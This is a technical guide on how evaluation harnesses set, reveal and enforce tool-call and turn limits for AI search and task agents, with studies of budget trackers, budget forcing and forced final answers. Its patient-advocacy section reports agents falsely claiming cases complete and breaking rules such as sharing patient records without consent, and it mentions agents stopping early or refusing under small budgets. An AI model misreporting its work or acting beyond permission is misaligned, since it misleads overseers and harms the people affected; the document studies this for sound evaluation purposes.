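The limits at which DeepDive-32B and DeepAgent improved are weak evidence of how many calls a current agent needs. Both were based on QwQ-32B, and DeepDive-32B's best BrowseComp score was 22.2%, far below the top of the current leaderboard.

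Very long searches can also turn up a benchmark's own answers, which led Anthropic to correct a score. To reduce this risk, the MiroMind Team keeps a blocklist of websites known to publish benchmark questions and answers, and adds new ones as it finds them.

### Why longer runs are less accurate

For nine of the ten models in *K-BrowseComp*, wrong runs used more searches on average than correct ones. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.1 searches when it was right and 9.2 when it was wrong. This difference does not by itself show that the extra searches caused the mistakes or that a lower limit would improve the score.

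A lower limit can reduce overall accuracy even when long runs are less accurate than short ones. In the invented pilot, 80% of the runs that finished within ten turns were correct, compared with 42% (5 of 12) of those that took 51 to 100 turns. The long runs were less accurate because harder questions take longer. Lowering the limit from 200 turns to 50 would cut off the long runs and raise accuracy among the answered questions from 66% to 72%. But accuracy over all questions would fall from 62% to 56%, because the six correct answers that came after turn 50 would be lost.

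The difficulty of the question only partly explains why some runs are longer. Lu and colleagues ran DeepDive-32B eight times on each of 266 BrowseComp questions. A single run was right 12.0% of the time. Choosing the most common of the eight answers raised accuracy to 18.8%, and choosing the answer from the run with the fewest tool calls raised it to 24.8%. All eight runs had the same question, so its difficulty can't explain why some were longer than others. Lu and colleagues think the agent stops early when it is confident of a good answer and keeps searching when it is unsure.

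The number of calls is a useful clue for choosing between finished answers, but it is not a reason to set a low limit.

More searching can still do harm. The MiroMind Team warn that when individual steps are unreliable, longer runs can accumulate errors and irrelevant material. An agent might have the right answer after 50 turns but replace it with a wrong one by turn 100. It would then score higher with a limit of 50 turns and a request for a final answer than with a limit of 100.

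If the harness scores unfinished runs as wrong, and the agent does not know its limit, a higher limit cannot lower accuracy except by chance. Every run that would have finished under the lower limit still finishes in the same way. A tester who sees accuracy fall should therefore check three possible causes in this order: random variation, telling the agent its limit, and forcing final answers.

Measuring the effect of a limit reliably requires changing the limit and keeping everything else the same. Counting the calls agents chose to make is not a substitute. *K-BrowseComp* acknowledges this about its own figures, so it also compares limits of 10 and 20 searches.

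### What a higher limit can repair

Before raising a limit, a tester can read the transcripts of failed pilot runs and sort them by how they ended.

| How the run failed | Would a higher limit help? |
|---|---|
| It reached the limit while still finding new evidence | Probably |
| It reached the limit while repeating similar searches | Probably not |
| The context window filled up first | No, but compaction might |
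| The agent stopped early with work left to do | Not unless the higher limit changes how the agent paces itself |
| The agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion | No |

Vasudevan and colleagues ran 14 models three times on each of the 47 cases in their patient-advocacy test, for a total of 1,974 runs. In 921 of them, the agent achieved everything the case required. Of the 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared the case finished while work remained, and 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. The other 90 ended before the limit without the agent declaring the case finished.

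Even if all 219 runs that reached the limit had succeeded with more actions, the share of completed cases would have risen only from 46.7% to 57.8%. The possible gain varies greatly between models. The last column below adds every run that used all 150 actions to the completed runs. It may be slightly too high, because 32 runs across all the models used all 150 actions and also completed the case.

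| Model | Average actions | Runs that used all 150 actions (of 141) | Cases completed | Most that a higher limit could give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71 | 8 | 81.6% | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86 | 27 | 62.4% | 81.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 96 | 47 | 52.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62 | 2 | 44.0% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 46 | 0 | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| Inkling | 127 | 76 | 7.8% | 61.7% |

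These ceilings assume that agents that stopped early would have stopped at the same point with a higher limit. This may not be true, because the prompt showed them how many actions they had left.

Many of the agents that stopped early also reported that they had finished. Reviewers found 717 final summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, but 233 of them (32%) were wrong. Raising the action limit would not help an agent that stops because it believes its work is done.

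Vasudevan and colleagues ran a further experiment to separate carrying out the work from deciding what to do. They gave two models a safe route through each case and kept the limit at 150. A run counted as a strict pass if it achieved every required outcome without breaking a rule, such as the one against sharing a patient's records without consent. The strict pass rate rose from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2 and from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

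Once they knew the route, 150 actions were nearly always enough for both models. Without it, Muse Spark ran out of actions in a third of its runs. With more actions, it might have found the route, or it might have used them on the same wrong parties. The experiment doesn't show which, but running it again with a higher limit could. Gemini 3.7 Flash never ran out, so its failures came from stopping before it had found what it needed.

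A higher limit is also unlikely to stop agents from breaking rules. Of the 921 runs that achieved every outcome, 254 broke at least one rule. In completed runs, the first action without permission typically came 42% of the way through, so agents were not breaking rules in a last-minute rush to finish. The runs that broke a rule were also longer than the valid ones, at 80 steps compared with 56.

A model's reasoning setting can affect its results as much as the number of actions it is allowed. When Vasudevan and colleagues lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's reasoning setting from high to low, its strict pass rate fell from 29.8% to 10.6% under the same action limit. A tester who runs a pilot with low reasoning to save money may therefore see failures that the limit did not cause, or choose a limit that does not suit the main test.

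Web-search agents fail in similar ways. A.X-4.0, another Korean model in *K-BrowseComp*, averaged only 1.4 searches in its wrong runs, although it was allowed ten. Other models searched a lot but settled on a candidate too soon. For one question, the agent had to identify a television drama from several clues and then find a song from its soundtrack. It started from the clues about the song, settled on the wrong drama, and returned a song from that drama. *K-BrowseComp* found that after an early choice like this, models tend to use their later searches to confirm it, so a higher limit may only lead to more searches about the wrong candidate.

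## Deciding whether the agent should know its limit

When an agent stops after 14 of its 100 allowed searches, it may have given up too easily, or it may not have known that it could continue. To interpret the result, a reader needs to know what the harness told the agent. Testers have five main choices about what to tell it.

| What the harness tells the agent | What the score measures |
|---|---|
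| Nothing | How well the agent decides for itself when to stop |
| The limit, once, at the start | How well it plans for a limit and keeps its own count |
| The amount left, after every tool call | How well it manages a known budget |
| A warning shortly before the limit | How well it searches unprompted and then finishes in time |
| To keep searching, whenever it tries to stop early | What it can find when pushed |

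Not telling the agent its limit works best when the limit is so high that few runs reach it. Under a tight hidden limit, the score also depends on luck, because the harness may stop an agent that explores widely before checking its candidate answers when it is one turn from the right one. The agent didn't know it needed to start checking sooner.

Telling the agent its limit once may have little effect. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) put the maximum number of searches in the opening prompt. When they raised it from 15 to 50, the open model Qwen3-2507 made only slightly more searches, and its accuracy sometimes fell.

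Warning the agent only when it nears its limit doesn't change its behaviour before then. The agent needs enough time after the warning to check a last fact and write its answer, so two or three turns before the limit is a sensible minimum.

Managing a budget is partly a separate skill from solving the task. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict at each step the minimum and maximum budget they would still need, and to raise an alert if they were unlikely to finish. Across five leading models, the correlation between task ability and budget awareness was only about 0.35. The models were too optimistic and kept using their budget on tasks they were unlikely to complete. Two agents could therefore swap places in a ranking when the tester reveals the limit.

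A test needs more than one stated limit to show whether an agent pays attention to them. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) uses three budgets for each type of task, and only the tightest is too small for the more expensive method of getting the answer. An agent that uses the same method under all three is ignoring its budget.

### Showing the agent what it has left

Liu and colleagues, at Google and the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested a running count in detail. When the agent did not know its limit, raising the limit from 10 to 100 calls per tool increased Gemini 2.5 Pro's BrowseComp accuracy only from 10.3% to 12.6%.

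Their Budget Tracker is text that the harness adds to the conversation. The opening prompt explains that the agent has one budget for search queries and another for web pages. Each query or page costs one unit, even if the agent requests several in one call. The prompt also recommends a strategy for each stage:

| Budget left | Queries per round | Pages per round | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5 varied ones | Up to 2–3 | Explore broadly |
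| 30–70% | 2–3 precise ones | 1–2 | Fill the main gaps |
| 10–30% | 1 | At most 1 | Check one critical fact or answer |
| Under 10% | One query or one page in total, if essential | | Answer, or reply "None" if still unsure |

After each tool result, the harness adds the number of queries and pages the agent has used and the number it has left.

With the tracker and a limit of 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8%, about the same as it had scored without the tracker at a limit of 100. Liu and colleagues point out that it used 40% fewer searches and cost 31% less. But when the limit was 10 in both cases, the agent cost more with the tracker than without it (6.8 cents per question instead of 5.2). It also made slightly more searches (8.5 instead of 7.9) and opened nearly twice as many pages (1.09 instead of 0.60).

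These figures have no error margins. Liu and colleagues ran each test three times with a limit of 100 and gave an error margin for each of those averages. HLE-Search, in the last column, is a set of 200 difficult exam questions that require searching.

| Model | Tracker | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 12.6 ± 1.2% | 31.5 ± 1.5% | 20.5 ± 0.5% |
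| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 14.6 ± 1.2% | 32.9 ± 0.5% | 21.8 ± 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 9.7 ± 0.5% | 26.5 ± 0.7% | 14.7 ± 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 10.7 ± 0.2% | 28.7 ± 1.7% | 17.3 ± 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 12.2 ± 0.6% | 29.1 ± 1.7% | 20.5 ± 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 14.0 ± 0.5% | 31.1 ± 1.2% | 23.0 ± 0.5% |

All nine scores rose with the tracker, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. The margins overlap in six of the nine comparisons, so any one of those six gains could be due to chance. But if the tracker had no effect, all nine scores would rise only about once in 500 such experiments, so the small gain is probably real.

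Without the tracker, none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's BrowseComp runs reached the limit of 100, so the tracker must have helped by making the agent search more or search differently, not by helping it finish in time. Liu and colleagues think the agent chose better strategies. In their example transcripts, the agent with the tracker searched broadly when it had a large budget and wrote narrow, precise queries when it had a small one. However, the tracker combines a count with advice on how to search, and these comparisons do not separate their effects, so the advice may account for much of the gain.

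The three models in the table are far behind current ones. Liu and colleagues also tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, but on software repair (the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified) rather than web search.

| Limit on tool calls | Tasks solved without tracker | Tasks solved with tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| 60 | 53.2% | not tested |
| 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

At a limit of 50, the tracker added 18.6 percentage points, although the average number of calls hardly changed (46.0 without it and 45.7 with it). The plain agent was using most of its calls, so the limit probably stopped many of its runs before it could submit a repair. An agent that knows it has few calls left can submit what it has. The pattern was similar in a customer-service test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the tracker added 7.7 points at a limit of 10 calls but only 2.4 at 30 and 4.2 at 50.

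Giving newer agents a count does not stop them from finishing too early. The agents in Vasudevan and colleagues' patient-advocacy test had a count, but most of their incomplete runs ended because they stopped with work left to do.

### BATS: planning, checking and starting again

Liu and colleagues then built a larger system around the tracker, called BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling). It works as follows:

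1. The agent sorts the clues in the question. It uses broad ones, such as a profession, to find candidates, and saves narrow ones, such as the margin of a lost election, for checking them.
2. It writes a plan in the form of a branching checklist. It marks each step as pending, done, failed or partly done, notes what the step cost, and keeps old steps so that it does not repeat them.
3. It searches and opens pages while the tracker shows what is left, and it revises the plan as it goes.
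4. When it proposes an answer, a separate prompt makes the model compare the answer with every clue and label each clue satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable.
5. The model then decides whether to accept the answer, continue on the same path or abandon it. This decision depends partly on the remaining budget.
6. After accepting an answer or abandoning a path, the agent starts a new attempt with a summary of the old one and whatever budget is left.
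7. When either budget runs out, a judge model chooses among the accepted answers. If there are none, the harness uses the last answer the agent proposed.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS scored 24.6% on BrowseComp, nearly double the plain agent's score. Liu and colleagues also tested versions with parts removed, which show where the improvement came from:

| Set-up | BrowseComp accuracy | Gain over previous row |
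|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 12.6% | |
| With the tracker | 14.6% | 2.0 points |
| With planning and checking too, stopping at the first accepted answer | 18.7% | 4.1 points |
| With further attempts until a budget runs out | 24.6% | 5.9 points |

Only 2 of the 12 points came from the tracker. The full system also did far more work, averaging 87 searches and 14 page visits per question. It cost about $1.10 per question, counting tokens and tool fees, compared with 9.9 cents for the plain agent.

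A fairer comparison gives the plain agent the same budget by running it repeatedly and taking the most common answer. BATS still did better on a sample of 200 questions. On BrowseComp-ZH, the version of BATS that stops at the first accepted answer reached 37% for about 23 cents per question, while repeated runs of the plain agent cost more than twice as much for a similar score. BATS uses a budget well, but it is a different agent, so its score should not count as the effect of telling a model its limit.

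### Pushing the agent to continue

Some agents stop searching early even when they have plenty of budget left. In an example from *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), the agent Search-R1 was allowed six searches but made only two and answered 1631, when the correct year was 1625. It had found when the Dutch founded the town of Philipsburg but had not checked whether the French reached the area first. The paper's remedy is to train an agent to adapt its searching to its budget.

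Budget forcing needs no training. When the agent submits an answer with budget left, the harness sends it a message asking it to keep searching. In Liu and colleagues' version, the message mentions the unused budget and suggests trying other sources. The harness repeats the message until the agent declines to use a tool five times in a row. This improved the plain agent's accuracy up to a ceiling, and adding the tracker raised it.

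Zeng and colleagues tested budget forcing on three open models with 100 BrowseComp questions. Each model was first told the maximum number of searches it could make. After it answered, the harness allowed more searches and prompted it to try another approach.

| Model | First allowance | Searches added each time | Best score without forcing | Best score with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 50 | 50 | 19% | 27% |
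| Qwen3-2507 | 15 | 15 | 8% | 18% |
| Kimi K2 | 30 | 30 | 11% | 14% |

A single push more than doubled GLM-4.5's tool use. Its score rose by eight points, which is a net gain of eight questions, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but all three models improved.

Zeng and colleagues report that pushing agents to continue too many times lowered their accuracy. GLM-4.5 and K2 did best after one push in tests of up to two, and Qwen3-2507 did best after five in tests of up to seven. The researchers suspect that models struggle to reason coherently over very long runs. The request to continue may also do harm, because an agent with a correct answer may take it as a sign that the answer was wrong.

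For this reason, the harness must push the agent whether or not its answer is correct. Pushing only after wrong answers reveals that the answer was wrong and gives the agent a second chance it would not have in real use. The tester should also save the agent's answer before each push. The first answer is voluntary, so a single run gives scores both with and without forcing, as long as the agent does not expect to be pushed. Comparing the answers also shows how many correct ones the agent abandoned.

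Extra searches may be more useful for checking answers than for finding them. GLM-4.5 used about 75 tool calls to find an answer to a BrowseComp question and 18 to check one. Zeng and colleagues ran the agent several times on each question and had a second agent, the verifier, score each answer by the share of the question's conditions it could confirm. Raising accuracy from 30% to 40% took about 500 extra tool calls per question when they only added search runs, and about 100 when they used the verifier. With 32 search runs per question and the verifier, accuracy reached 54%.

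### Letting a controller decide

A harness can also make the budget decisions itself. Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, built a controller for agents with limits on both tool calls and output tokens. At each step it chooses between searching, breaking the question into smaller ones, and answering. It gives each possible action a score:

score = max(0, progress + structure − penalty) / cost.

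Progress estimates how much the action would help. Structure covers signs such as a missing link between two facts or a search going in circles. The penalty makes searching or splitting the question into parts less attractive when the budget is tight. Cost is how much of the budget the action is expected to use, on a scale that also depends on how much is left.

In a hypothetical example, searching has a combined progress and structure value of 0.6 and a cost of 0.5, while answering has a value of 0.2 and a cost of 0.2. With plenty of budget the penalty is zero, so searching scores 1.2, answering scores 1.0 and the agent searches. Later, the penalty for searching rises to 0.3, so searching scores 0.6 and the agent answers.

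The controller applies fixed rules before choosing the action with the highest score. For example, it requires a minimum amount of searching on questions that combine several facts. After the search, other rules may correct the form of the answer, such as by changing a "yes" to a "no", but only when the evidence makes the change safe.

Fang and colleagues tested the controller on four sets of questions that require several linked facts, with three models and four budget levels. The controller did better overall than four other methods under the same limits, though its advantage was smaller for some models and question sets. The penalty contributed most of the gain. The drawback for comparing models is that the controller manages the budget for them, so the score no longer measures how well each model manages its own.

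### Stating a price for each call

An evaluation can set a price for each search instead of a limit on searches. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models an imaginary $10,000 to spend on web searches across 500 questions. The prompt stated the price of a search and how many questions the model had answered and searches it had made so far. One version also stated how many more searches the model could afford, while the other left the model to work this out.

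At $50 per search, the budget pays for 200 searches. A model that has made 150 can afford 50 more, so it should save them for the questions where searching helps most.

Most of the six open models searched less as the price rose, but they overspent even when the prompt stated how many searches were left. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to its budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Llama 3.2 and Mistral Small 3.1 hardly responded to the price. When the models had to work out for themselves how many searches were left, all six failed to control their spending. They were also poor at choosing which questions to search for, and most benefited slightly less from searching when the prompt mentioned cost.

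These models have between 3 and 120 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. The harness can easily do the arithmetic whatever the model's size. Unless a tester is measuring whether a model can work with prices, they should show the model how many calls it has left and have the harness enforce the limit.

*AllocBench* (2026) tests whether an agent will use part of its budget to build a tool that lets later tasks use less of it. Leading models could divide a budget sensibly when the problem was abstract, but failed when they had to write the tool. Good results on a simple budgeting exercise may therefore not carry over to real work.

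### Anthropic's task budgets

Some companies now build a running count into their models' interfaces. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting, `task_budget`, that gives Claude a token budget for a whole task, including its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and written output. Anthropic's servers add a countdown to the conversation, which Claude uses to pace its work and finish in an orderly way.

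The countdown subtracts each piece of text only once, even though the harness resends the conversation with every request. In Anthropic's example, the budget is 100,000 tokens. Claude generates 5,000, leaving 95,000. It then receives a tool result of 2,800 tokens and writes another 4,000, leaving 88,200. After a second result of 1,200 tokens and a report of 6,000, it has 81,000 left.

The budget is advisory, so Claude may exceed it, for instance when stopping in the middle of an action would do more harm than finishing. A separate setting, `max_tokens`, puts a hard limit on the output of each request, but a task can include many requests. A tester who needs a hard limit on the whole task must enforce it in the harness.

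The countdown can go wrong in several ways:

- If the tester's own program replaces old messages with a summary, the countdown restarts at the full budget unless the program passes on the amount left. Anthropic's built-in compaction does not have this problem.
- If the program subtracts past use from the budget and also resends the full conversation, the countdown falls too fast and Claude finishes early.
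- A new user message without tool results, such as "Continue", starts a fresh budget. A harness that uses budget forcing therefore gives Claude a new allowance with each push.
- If the budget is clearly too small, Claude may refuse the task, do only part of it or stop early, as Anthropic warned in an earlier version of the page.

Anthropic's minimum budget is 20,000 tokens. Anthropic recommends choosing a budget by running a sample of tasks without one, measuring how many tokens each task uses, and starting at the 99th percentile.

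Not every Claude model supports task budgets. Anthropic lists Claude Sonnet 5 as unsupported, although Li's example code sets a budget for it. Testers should confirm that their model supports task budgets before reporting that it was told its limit.

### Are the scores still comparable?

One objection to budget messages is that they give the agent extra help. If one agent gets a countdown and another does not, a difference in their scores may come from the message. This effect can be large: in the coding test, the tracker added 18.6 points without any change to the model.

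Using the same message for every agent solves only part of the problem. A company can train its models to use its own countdown, and a competitor's model can't receive that countdown in the same form. Anthropic's published BrowseComp scores come from runs where Claude was told its budget of 3 million tokens. Li explains that this lets the model pace itself "instead of giving up early". Testers who run Claude without the countdown may get a lower score, but if they include it, they must decide what equivalent message to give the other models.

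A tight hidden limit, however, tests a situation few users face. A company with a small search budget can easily tell its agent. People taking an exam know how long they have, and nobody would call that unfair help. In the coding test, the 36.8% score under a hidden limit of 50 calls is weak evidence of how Gemini 3 Flash would perform for a customer who told it about the limit.

This reply is convincing for tight limits but weaker for generous ones. Many users set no budget and expect the agent to stop when it has a good answer. For them, a test with a high hidden limit is realistic, and telling the agent about unused searches would hide whether it stops on its own.

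The choice should therefore depend on the purpose of the test. If the limit is low enough to stop many runs, the harness should show every agent how much of its allowance remains. If the limit is there only to catch runaway agents, it is better not to mention it. A comparison of finished products should use each company's recommended settings, including any built-in countdown, because customers would get the same settings.

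In a comparison of models, the message should contain only the count, for example "12 searches used, 8 left". Advice such as the Budget Tracker's may suit one model better than another, and it makes the score partly a test of the advice. The published results should include the message's exact wording and how often it appeared.

Testers can also measure the message's effect directly by running the same 100 or 200 questions with and without it. If the message raises every agent's score by about the same amount, it does not affect the ranking. If one agent gains ten points and another gains none, testers should publish both sets of scores.

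## Deciding what happens when the limit is reached

An agent that reaches its limit without answering may still have found the answer. In the invented search for the botanist Ida Sollner, the agent found the last piece of evidence in its fifth turn and wrote her name in its sixth. A limit of five turns would have stopped it with all the evidence in the conversation but no answer to grade. The tester's policy for unfinished runs determines whether such a run earns a point.

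### Four policies

The simplest policy is to score the run as a failure, as Li advises when the harness raises its error after 100 requests. However, Li's function returns the transcript and token counts only when the agent finishes, so both are lost when a run reaches the limit. A tester who copies the code should save them before raising the error, or some of the longest runs will be missing from the cost figures.

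The second policy, which UK AISI uses in Inspect, is to score whatever output exists when the run stops. That output is nearly always marked incorrect. For a search agent, it is usually a tool call and perhaps some planning text. If the text names three candidates, one of them correct, and the scorer only checks whether the correct name appears, the agent gets a point for an answer it never chose. The scorer should therefore accept only text in the required answer format.

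Under the third policy, the harness removes the agent's tools and prompts it for a final answer. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), an agent that reaches the ten-turn limit gets one more turn, without tools, and the message "Please give your final answer now."

The fourth policy is to start a new model call that only writes the answer, using the question and the evidence collected so far. The harness can leave out failed searches and shorten long pages, which helps when the original conversation has filled the context window. If a different model writes the answer, the score depends on both models. A comparison of agents should therefore either have each tested model write its own answers or use the same model to write the answers for every agent.

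These policies apply only to runs that reach a limit. If a run breaks because the search service fails, the agent has not had its full allowance, so the tester should run the question again. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) allows a rerun only after an infrastructure failure, never to change an answer the agent has already given.

### How answers get lost

The most common loss happens when the last allowed turn is a tool call. If the harness runs the call, the agent has no turn left to read the result. If the harness does not run it, the conversation ends with a call that has no result, and many model interfaces reject attempts to continue from there. Before asking for an answer, the harness should add a placeholder result, such as a note that the limit prevented the search.

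The context window can also be too full for an answer. To prevent this, the harness can check before each research turn that

c + g + o + a ≤ W,

where c is the current length of the conversation, g the longest reply the model may write, o the longest result a tool may return, a the space kept for the final instruction and answer, and W the size of the window.

In the Dr.Credit tests, Zhu and colleagues used a window of 32,768 tokens, with up to 8,192 tokens per reply and 4,096 per search result. If the harness also kept 8,192 tokens for the final step, this check would end the research once the conversation passed 12,288 tokens. That is safe but often ends the research sooner than necessary, because most replies are much shorter than the maximum. The harness can instead check after each tool result and, if too little space is left, shorten or delete the newest result before asking for the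 answer.

In *QRAE* (2026), the harness discards the oldest entries in the conversation until the rest fits. The question and the format instructions are usually the oldest entries, so a tester who uses this method needs to exempt them.

Li warns that compaction can also lose the question. If the summary omits the answer format, the agent may find the right answer but write it without the tags that the harness looks for. Li's instructions require each summary to include both the question and the sentence about the tags. The standard summarising prompt does not require this because Anthropic wrote it for any kind of task.

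Frequent compaction makes a run more likely to lose the question or the answer format. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping the format, 86% of runs would still have it after three compactions, but only 60% after ten. It is safer for the harness to add the question and format back after every compaction.

An agent can also find the answer and fail to state it. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) built a controller that detects stalled searches and can force an agent to answer. In one run, Tongyi DeepResearch was asked to name a film. By its 13th iteration, it had essentially identified *Lipstick* and was checking that no other film fitted. The controller stopped it there, but its final response omitted the title, so the judge marked it wrong. Without the controller, the agent answered correctly after 37 iterations.

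### A recipe for a forced final answer

1. Reserve one turn and enough tokens for the answer, and say whether the published limit includes that turn.
2. When the agent reaches the limit, finish or cancel any tool call that is still running, and make sure every call has a result.
3. Disable the tools in the request to the model. An instruction not to use them is weaker, because the model may ignore it.
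4. Tell the model that it cannot search any more, and restate the question and the answer format.
5. State whether the model may answer "I don't know".
6. Extract the answer. If the reply is malformed, allow the same number of retries for every agent, preferably none or one.
7. Log the answer as forced, together with the limit that triggered it and the tokens the final step used.

In pseudocode, with a limit on research turns and one extra turn for the answer:

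```
turns = 0
reason = "turn limit"

while turns < MAX_RESEARCH_TURNS:
    if space_left(conversation) < MAX_REPLY + MAX_RESULT + ANSWER_SPACE:
        reason = "context limit"
        break
    reply = call_model(conversation, tools=SEARCH_TOOLS)
    turns = turns + 1
    if reply has no tool calls:
        return log(parse(reply), type="voluntary")
    add reply and its tool results to conversation

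add final_instruction(question, answer_format) to conversation
reply = call_model(conversation, tools=NONE)
answer = parse(reply)          # empty if no valid answer
return log(answer, type="forced", reason=reason)
```

Testers differ in how they count the answer turn. *QRAE* limits its agents to 50 rounds. For one agent, OpenPangu, it reserves two of the 50 model requests for the final answer, which leaves 48 for research. *VisSearch-Bench* (2026), a test of searching with images, allows 30 search rounds and 60 calls to tools that gather evidence, and neither limit includes the final submission. *W&D* (2026) shows the agent at each step how many steps remain. When none remain, the harness prompts it to answer in the specified format without calling tools.

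In Inspect, a tester can set the research limits on one block of code with `apply_limits` and the option `catch_errors=True`. When the agent reaches a limit, the block ends, and the program can then request the final answer outside it. Any limit on the whole run must be higher, because the block does not catch errors from limits set outside it. If the outer limit counts tokens, `suspend_token_limit` exempts the final answer from it.

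Different agents may need different format instructions. Soudani and colleagues wrote a separate one for each of their seven agents because each had its own way of marking an answer. One agent had to use a "finish" action, while another had to put its answer between tags. Some agents needed stronger wording when forced to answer, such as an order to put only the short answer between the tags. With a single instruction for all seven, some agents might have lost points for format alone.

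Whether to allow "I don't know" as a final answer depends on the scoring. The BrowseComp judge in Li's guide marks each answer correct, incorrect or abstained, and accuracy is the share marked correct. Guessing can't lower this score, so a tester who wants the highest accuracy should ask for the most likely answer. If wrong answers would do harm in real use, the tester should let the agent abstain and report wrong answers separately from abstentions. The opening prompt should also allow abstention, so that answers given before the limit follow the same rule as those forced at the limit.

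The harness can also request the answer in a copy of the conversation and then continue the original run. Soudani and colleagues did this during their runs to find out when each agent could first answer correctly. They allowed the reply "no candidate" so that agents with little evidence did not have to make up an answer.

### How published systems force an answer

Published harnesses differ in when they demand an answer and in what they give the model to work with.

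| System | When the harness demands an answer | What the model answers from |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | The conversation reaches the context limit | The conversation so far |
| Budget-Aware Value Tree | There is no answer yet, and the agent has no tool calls left or at most 20% of its output tokens | The most promising unfinished line of research |
| Dr.Credit | The agent reaches the turn or context limit without a valid report | The question and the collected record |

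The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) gives limits of 128 tool calls and 128,000 tokens of context. According to Soudani and colleagues, the harness adds an instruction once the conversation reaches the context limit. In their adaptation, the instruction tells the agent that it has reached this limit, must stop calling tools, and should think again and give the answer it considers most likely.

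This rule could change Tongyi's score considerably, because it gives another chance to runs that overflow the context window, as many did in Liu and Zhu's test. Two testers could therefore use the same model, questions and limits and still publish different results.

A forced answer cannot make up for missing evidence, though. In another run that Soudani and colleagues describe, Tongyi searched for 89 iterations, found none of the 12 relevant documents and ended without an answer. Forcing one would have produced little more than a guess.

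Some harnesses act before the context window is full. In the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), the harness for one set of image-search tasks forces a final answer as the conversation approaches the limit of 512,000 tokens. The report's harness for BrowseComp discards the conversation instead.

*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes Budget-Aware Value Tree, a system that explores several lines of research as branches of a tree. After each step, the model doing the research also acts as a critic and estimates how close the branch is to a correct answer. The search normally continues until the budget runs out, and the system then returns the highest-scoring answer. If there is no answer by then, the system picks the highest-scoring unfinished branch and tells the model that it "MUST ANSWER NOW" without calling tools.

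The 20% reserve is too small when the budget is small. With the smallest budget of 1,000 output tokens, the reserve is 200, but a single reply can take up to 512. An agent with 250 tokens left hasn't reached the reserve, so it can continue working, and its next reply can use all of them. The final answer then has to go over the budget. With the largest budget of 8,000 tokens, the reserve is 1,600, enough for three replies of maximum length. A fixed reserve based on how long an answer can be is more reliable than a percentage.

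The trigger also doesn't always end the search. In the published algorithm, the agent can continue if it still has tool calls and tokens, and a later voluntary answer may replace the forced one. The log should therefore record both whether the trigger fired and which answer the system returned.

For Dr.Credit, Zhu and colleagues stop tool use when an agent reaches the turn or context limit without a valid report. The tested model then completes the report from the original question and the record it has collected. No other model helps, so the score still reflects the tested agent's own work. The report must fit in the remaining context, so an agent that has filled its window with search results has less room to write.

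Zhu and colleagues applied the same rule when they tested agents with budgets of 2 to 14 research turns. Every agent had to write a report at the end of its budget, so they could compare report quality across budgets. If they had scored unfinished runs as zero, the results would partly have reflected how many agents finished in time. These budgets exclude the turn spent writing the report, which the turn limit in their main test includes, so a budget of 14 corresponds to a limit of 15 there.

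### Matching the policy to the task

Forcing a final answer works best for questions with one short answer, because the model needs only a few tokens to give it and the judge can mark it like a voluntary one.

Lists need more care because a wrong guess can lower the score. For DeepSearchQA, Li uses a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of listed items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the agent listed):

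F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

When the answer is a list, the final instruction should ask only for items that the agent has evidence for, because wrong guesses can lower the score. Suppose the correct list has three items and the agent has found two. If it lists only those two, its precision is 1, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 is 0.8. If it adds three wrong guesses, its precision falls to 2/5 and its F1 to 0.5.

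A forced report can earn partial credit if the judge scores it against a list of requirements. Some agents write their report as they go. AgentCPM-Report, which Soudani and colleagues tested, alternates between searching and drafting, so it may have a usable draft when it reaches the limit. Scoring that draft would favour it over an agent that writes everything at the end, so it is fairer to ask every agent for a final report.

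When the task is to change something, such as files, a database or a website, the tester should score the result as it stands when the limit is reached. If the agent had to repair a program, the tester runs the program's tests on the files the agent left behind, and a statement from the agent that the repair is complete doesn't affect the score. If the agent had to file an expense claim and filled in the form without submitting it, the tester should count the claim as not filed.

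Giving such an agent one last action would raise its limit by one. It could also do harm, because an agent told to finish immediately might submit a half-completed form. The tester can avoid this by telling the agent in advance how many actions it has left.

Before it scores the result, the harness should also stop any programs the agent left running, because they could change the files during scoring. A command interrupted by a time limit may leave a file only partly written. The tester should decide before the test whether a running command may finish, and apply the same rule to every agent.

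Some tasks require both a change and an answer, such as fixing a fault and explaining what caused it. The harness can save the state of the files, then prompt the agent for the explanation with tools disabled, and score the two parts separately.

A safety test should still count what an agent did before it reached the limit. If an agent copied private data in its tenth turn and reached its limit in its fiftieth, the test should record the copying even though the agent never finished its task.

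### Stopping runs whose outcome is predictable

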